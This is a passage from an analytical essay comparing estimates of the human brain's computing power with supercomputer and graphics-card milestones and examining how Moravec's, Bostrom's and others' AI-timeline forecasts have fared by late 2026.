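There is clear evidence that later estimates drew on earlier ones. Carlsmith used Sandberg and Bostrom's work in his review of earlier estimates, and he consulted more than 30 experts, including Sandberg, Hanson and Drexler. He also made the same mistake as Bostrom had in 2001, crediting *Mind Children* with an estimate of 10^14 when the book's figure was 10^13. He may have got this from the 2008 report, which gives a single figure for Moravec's publications of 1988, 1998 and 1999.

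But people outside the circle made similar calculations. Carver Mead, a chip designer at the California Institute of Technology, estimated 10^16 operations per second in 1990, the same as Merkle's estimate from counting synapses. Mead assumed 10^16 synapses and ten pulses per second at each, which should have given him 10^17, as Carlsmith's notes suggest. Anyone who multiplies the number of synapses by their firing rate will get a similar figure, whether or not they have read Merkle. This supports the second explanation, though only for the number of signals, because anatomists cannot count how much computation each signal requires.

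Bostrom's and Carlsmith's highest figures are both near 10^17, but they combine different signal counts with different allowances per signal. Bostrom assumed 5 × 10^16 signals per second and five bits for each, while Carlsmith assumed at most 10^15 signals per second and up to 100 operations for each. The number of signals fell fiftyfold as estimates of the firing rate improved, but the allowance per signal rose twentyfold. If Carlsmith had allowed only one operation per signal, his upper figure would have been 10^15. He did not simply copy Bostrom's number, but he came close to it because of his allowance for complications, which was a judgement about how much detail a model needs rather than a biological measurement.

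The choice of how much detail to model affects the estimates more than any of the measurements do. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the compute needed for the same brain at different levels of detail and got results from 10^15 to 10^43. Estimates between 10^13 and 10^17 agree largely because they use similarly simple models. Many neuroscientists would also choose a simple model, so the choice is not peculiar to the transhumanist mailing lists, but the agreement among the estimates is not evidence that it is right.

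Estimates that start from what the brain does could be a better check, because they don't require counting signals. Drexler made one in 2019 by comparing the computing used by networks for vision, speech recognition and translation with the share of the brain that does similar work. He concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s was probably enough to match the brain. Carlsmith considered a similar estimate based on the visual cortex and a network that needs about 10^10 FLOP/s to classify ten images per second. But the visual cortex does much more than classify images, and the networks he looked at made mistakes that people do not. He treated the result as weak evidence that his main range was not much too low.

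Sandberg and Bostrom proposed a more direct test. Researchers would build the most detailed model they could of a small piece of nervous tissue, then remove detail until the model's behaviour changed noticeably. This would show how much computing each signal needs, at least in that tissue.

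## What the forecasts said and what happened

Moravec and Bostrom forecast when computers would reach a given speed and when machines would match human intelligence. Most of their hardware dates have passed, and those forecasts were accurate. Their dates for machine intelligence mostly fall between 2028 and 2040, so they cannot be checked yet, but readers have disagreed about whether Moravec also gave a much earlier date.

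### When computers reached each speed

The supercomputer dates in the table come from TOP500, which has ranked the world's fastest computers since 1993 by their speed on Linpack, a program that solves a very large set of equations. For cheap machines, the table uses Nvidia's published speeds and launch prices for its graphics cards, which do far more arithmetic per dollar than a computer's main processor.

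| Operations per second | Kind of computer | Forecast | Date reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | $10 million supercomputer | before 2010 (Moravec, 1988) | November 2003 |
| 10^13 | $1,000 personal computer | by 2030 (Moravec, 1988) | 2017 |
| 10^14 | Fastest supercomputer | 2004 to 2008 (Bostrom, 1998) | June 2005 |
| 10^14 | $1,000 personal computer | 2020s (Moravec, 1998) | 2018 with 16-bit numbers, 2025 with 32-bit numbers |
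| 10^17 | Fastest supercomputer | 2015 to 2024 (Bostrom, 1998) | June 2018 |
| 10^17 | $1,000 personal computer | – | not yet |

These speeds are in different units. Moravec's forecast was in instructions per second, and Bostrom's 10^17 was originally in bits per second. Linpack measures floating-point operations on 64-bit numbers. Makers usually rate graphics cards on 32-bit numbers, but the cards run faster on the 16-bit or shorter numbers that are accurate enough for neural networks. Conversions between these units are so rough that any of these dates could be off by several years.

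A supercomputer first passed 10^13 in June 2002, when Japan's Earth Simulator, a climate-modelling machine, reached 3.6 × 10^13, according to TOP500's *No. 1 system from June 2002 to June 2004*. Moravec had forecast that a $10 million machine would reach 10^13 before 2010, and his assumed growth rate implied a date of about 2003. In 2003, researchers at Virginia Tech built a machine that did so by linking 1,100 Apple desktop computers. TOP500 lists it at just over 10^13, third in the world, and GCN (2004), a trade magazine, gave the cost as $5.2 million.

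IBM's BlueGene/L passed 10^14 operations per second in TOP500's *June 2005* (2005), with 1.4 × 10^14. This fits Bostrom's dates and Moravec's remark in 1998 that the best supercomputers would be more than powerful enough within a decade. By November BlueGene/L was twice as fast and still the only computer above 10^14, according to TOP500 (2005). Moravec had foreseen that such machines would not go to AI researchers, and BlueGene/L belonged to the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons.

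Summit, an IBM machine at the Oak Ridge laboratory, reached 1.2 × 10^17 operations per second in TOP500's *June 2018* (2018). The previous leader had reached 9.3 × 10^16, according to ServerWatch's *Top500 Supercomputer List Crowns New U.S. Champ* (2018). Summit therefore passed Bostrom's rounded figure of 10^17, but his dates of 2015 and 2024 were for his unrounded figure of 2.5 × 10^17. Japan's Fugaku passed that in 2020, so his forecast holds for either figure.

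Bostrom had trusted Moore's law only until about 2012, but the speed of the fastest supercomputers has kept doubling at a rate within his range for much longer. Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026) reports that LineShine led the November 2026 ranking with 2.2 × 10^18 operations per second. That is about 1.5 million times the speed of the machine he started from in December 1997, or one doubling every 17 months. Growth has slowed since Summit, with the record doubling only about every two years.

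For cheap computers, the answer depends more on what counts as an operation. Nvidia's GTX 1080 Ti, launched in 2017 at $699, performs 1.1 × 10^13 operations per second on 32-bit numbers. That leaves about $300 of a $1,000 budget for the rest of the computer, which is tight but possible, so Moravec's 1988 forecast came true some thirteen years early. The result is less clear for his revised forecast of 10^14 in the 2020s. A $999 card reached that speed in 2018, but only with 16-bit numbers. The first Nvidia gaming card to reach it with 32-bit numbers was the RTX 5090, released in January 2025 at $1,999, or about $1,000 at the prices of 1998, when Moravec's paper appeared.

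Moravec was less successful at predicting the technology. He expected components that exploit the interference of electron waves to begin replacing conventional transistors in chips by the late 2000s. Engineers instead kept the conventional transistor and used thousands of modest processors in parallel, an option Bostrom had listed.

Carl Shulman, who wrote a paper with Bostrom on the difficulty of evolving intelligence, said in 2021 that Moravec and Kurzweil had not foreseen how much the fall in computing prices would slow. Graphics card prices support this. Between the $699 card of 2017 and Nvidia's $999 card of 2025, the amount of 32-bit arithmetic a dollar buys doubled about every four years. Moravec's forecast still came true on time because he had assumed a slower rate than the yearly doubling of the late 1990s. Kurzweil forecast in 2001 that $1,000 would buy 2 × 10^16 operations per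 second by 2023, but cards near that price were still several hundred times too slow in 32-bit arithmetic that year.

### Did Moravec predict human-level AI by 2010?

The dispute over *Mind Children* began with a newer forecast. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, estimated when AI might transform the world, based largely on how much computation it would take to train a system comparable to the brain. Her report, as summarised in *Biological Anchors*, put the chance of this happening at 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

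Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, argued against this way of forecasting. The essay is a dialogue that opens in 1988 with an imaginary Moravec predicting strong AI "in 2010 or thereabouts", because supercomputers will by then perform 10^13 operations per second. Later characters include Kurzweil and OpenPhil, who defends Cotra's report, and Yudkowsky treats both as repeating the same mistake. If Moravec did predict 2010, the method clearly failed in that case.

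Several readers objected in the comments. The pseudonymous writer Gwern pointed out that Moravec, in his 1998 paper, expected $1,000 machines to reach human-level computing power in the 2020s but did not say how much longer the software would take. Yudkowsky replied that by 1998 Moravec had seen ten more years pass and might have changed his date. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, called Yudkowsky's interpretation uncharitable and probably a misreading. He traced the supposed prediction to the book's sentence about ten teraops being "available in a $10 million supercomputer before 2010", and noted that the same sentence gives 2030 for a personal computer. Christiano thought Moravec expected AI to transform the world sometime between 2010 and 2030, with wide error bars.

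Daniel Kokotajlo, who also forecasts AI, then skimmed the book. He found that it predicts human-equivalent computing power on a personal computer in forty years, and seems to predict that machines will surpass people in every important way within fifty years.

Kirkus Reviews (1988) quotes the opening sentence of Moravec's book, in which he expects that "robots with human intelligence will be common within fifty years", or by 2038. The publisher's description gives forty years for human equivalence in machines, or 2028. Moravec (1998) also recalled, in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface*, that he had predicted humanlike performance forty years ahead in the earlier book. He could have misremembered the date in his own favour, but the Kirkus review was published before he had any reason to do so.

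Yudkowsky's date is therefore wrong. In 1988 Moravec thought a supercomputer would reach human-equivalent speed by 2010, but he no longer expected anyone to give AI researchers one. The misreading is understandable because the book's graph marks human equivalence for both supercomputers and personal computers, and a reader who assumes that AI arrives with the first adequate machine will pick the earlier point.

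Moravec's dates slipped, however. In 1978 he thought a crash programme might produce humanlike machines in ten years. In both 1988 and 1998 he expected them in forty years. He explained in the 1998 preface that the task had turned out slightly harder than he had expected, and that faster growth in computing had made up only part of the difference. He also guessed that his schedule was too optimistic in the short run and too cautious in the long run.

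### The argument that does not depend on the date

Most of Yudkowsky's argument still holds after the correction. He argued that the date of human-level AI depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power a mind requires at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph only the first, and not knowing either of the others is enough to ruin the forecast. The computing power required falls as people learn more, so the rising supply will meet it at some point, but nobody can tell when from the supply alone.

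Yudkowsky compared forecasting AI from the brain's computing speed to forecasting it from the brain's power use. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would forecast that AI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because brains and chips obviously use energy in completely different ways. He thought they would use computation just as differently, and that the comparison of speeds seems more sensible only because people know less about how each one computes.

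The analogy goes too far, because computation is closer to what a mind does than electricity is, and in at least one case, the retina, a program and a piece of brain do similar work. Yudkowsky has his imaginary Moravec make a related argument: evolution found intelligence without foresight, so engineers with as much computing power should not find intelligence very hard to build. Yudkowsky answers that the supercomputers of 1988 should then have matched a spider's vision and agility.

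Shulman defended Moravec on different grounds. Over the history of AI, computing power has grown by many orders of magnitude and the number of researchers by only a few, so a forecaster who tracks computing power is tracking the input that changes most. He thought Moravec's methods looked good for such a hard problem, even though AI was by then years behind Moravec's schedule. The faster growth of computing power is a good reason to give hardware a large place in a forecast, but it doesn't replace the missing graphs.

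By late 2026, Cotra's median of 2052 looks much too late, though that does not quite vindicate anyone else's method. Yudkowsky expected AI sooner than she did but offered few numbers. The closest he came to giving one was a bet at even odds on 2030, which he did not make entirely seriously.

### AI in late 2026

None of the main dates for human-level machines has arrived. Moravec's 1988 book points to 2028 for human equivalence and 2038 for intelligent robots being common. In his 1999 article, he gave 2040 for a freely moving machine with human intellectual abilities. Bostrom argued for the first third of the 21st century, which ends in 2033.

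METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures progress by the length of task a model can complete half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), it reported that the best public models had reached up to 27 hours, compared with about one hour in March 2025, and that the length was doubling every 3.6 months. Most of the tasks involve software, and a computer can check the answers to the longest ones, so the figure does not apply directly to other kinds of work.

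Epoch AI, a research group, tested six recent models on its own staff's work and graded the results by hand. It reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) that no model met the standard it expects of an employee on any of the tasks. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% of that standard and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, stick with their first attempt and miss the most important findings, although two of them matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

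These results are consistent with each other if models do best on tasks that have a clear test of success. They also make Moravec's 1988 dates look reasonable. Two years before 2028, machines are not yet humanlike, but they do a good part of the work of skilled professionals, which few people in 1988 expected within forty years. If progress continues at roughly the rate METR measured, his date of 2040 may be too late for intellectual work. However, he was forecasting robots, which have done less well.

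### The landscape of human competence

In his 1998 paper, Moravec pictured human abilities as a landscape in which height stands for how hard an ability is for a machine. Arithmetic and rote memorisation are the lowlands, theorem proving and chess are the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction are the peaks. Growing computer power is a flood that drowned the lowlands fifty years earlier and had since reached the foothills. He wrote that at that rate the flood would cover the peaks within another half century, or by about 2048.

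Moravec based the order on an argument about evolution that he had set out in *The Universal Robot*. Animals have depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so natural selection has refined those abilities far more than abstract reasoning. People find them easy because so much of the brain is good at them. Moravec pointed to two desk-sized computers at Carnegie Mellon that played chess at grandmaster level if somebody typed in the moves. At the time, roboticists could build only a complex and unreliable machine for picking up the chess pieces.

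He was right that machines would take over theorem proving early, if "early" means before they could do everything else. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, December 2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in six months, during a wave of AI results. But theorem proving was much harder than he suggested. EQP proved an algebra conjecture in 1996, and the AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis came thirty years later, in November 2026.

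Driving shows how hard perception and movement were. In 1995 Carnegie Mellon's Navlab V crossed the United States and steered itself more than 95% of the way. The remaining few per cent took until 2020, when Waymo, a sister company of Google, opened a driverless taxi service to the general public in Phoenix. Vision is still a weak point for language models. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, November 2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that are easy for people. The best five got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but visual perception accounted for 73% of the models' wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text. The questions grew out of earlier ones that some model had failed, so the exam selects for weaknesses, but this did not guarantee that vision would be one of them.

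Social interaction does not fit the order well. Chatbots were holding fluent conversations by the end of 2022, almost four years before the wave of mathematical results. Moravec could have anticipated this from his own evolutionary argument, because language evolved recently. The abilities to read a face and earn a group's trust are much older, and he may yet be right about those. He also did not foresee that language models would have an enormous supply of written conversation to learn from, while nobody had recorded human movement on that scale.

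He expected small home vacuum robots by 2005, and iRobot began selling the Roomba in 2002. He expected the first "universal robots" by 2010. They would be as big as people, have lizardlike minds running at 5,000 MIPS, and learn almost any simple chore from a program. Mouselike, monkeylike and humanlike generations were to follow about ten years apart. Nobody was selling the lizardlike robot in 2010, although ordinary desktop computers were already much faster than 5,000 MIPS. If one floating-point operation counts as one instruction, the graphics card of 2017 runs at about 11 million MIPS, twice what he allowed for the monkey.

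In 1999 Moravec described what would count against his view. If greater computing power does not eventually lead to human abilities, he wrote, people will find skills that robots still lack after computers have enough power to match the whole brain. By his figures, cheap computers have only just reached that point, so the test has barely begun. The absence of the lizard-level robot he forecast is early evidence against his belief that hardware determines the rate of progress, at least in robotics. It is weaker evidence against his estimate of the brain's computing power, since a robot can also fail because it lacks the right program, training data or a capable hand.

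### Why the dates cannot confirm 10^14

If machines do match people in 2028, the date will fit many other estimates of the brain's speed as well as it fits Moravec's, depending on which computer has to match the brain. A computer at Moravec's price performs around 10^14 operations per second, and the fastest supercomputer performs 2.2 × 10^18.

AI companies have more computing power than either. 翁 (2026), in *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一*, reported an Epoch AI estimate that the world's installed AI hardware equals over 15 million of Nvidia's H100 processors. Each performs about 10^15 operations per second with 16-bit numbers, which gives a total of about 1.5 × 10^22 operations per second. According to the same article, only 27 new machines entered the TOP500 in November 2026, the fewest ever, because much of the new hardware now goes into AI data centres. The ranking therefore leaves out more and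 more of the computers that matter most for AI.

Moravec had tied his date to $1,000 machines because he thought nobody would pay for AI on anything larger. Companies did pay, and the AI of 2026 came out of data centres costing billions of dollars. Even if the AI he forecast arrives on schedule, it will not have been developed on $1,000 machines as he expected.

His figure is also for running a mind, whereas most of that money went on hardware for training models and serving many copies of them. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023. A computer running at Moravec's estimate for the brain, 10^14 operations per second, would need more than 6,000 years to perform that many. Someone who had predicted the training computation by multiplying his estimate by the roughly twenty years a human takes to grow up would have been too low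 by a factor of several hundred, even though GPT-4 was still well short of human ability.

Algorithms also changed over the same period, and the speed a computer needs for a given ability depends on the algorithm it runs. Stockfish, for example, matched Kasparov's level of play with a tiny fraction of Deep Blue's computing power. If researchers had found better algorithms sooner, capable AI might have arrived when cheap computers were far slower, and the same reasoning would have seemed to confirm a much lower estimate of the brain's computing power.

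Humanlike AI did not exist in 2005, when BlueGene/L passed 10^14 operations per second. That does not refute Moravec's estimate either, because he assumed very efficient programs that nobody had.
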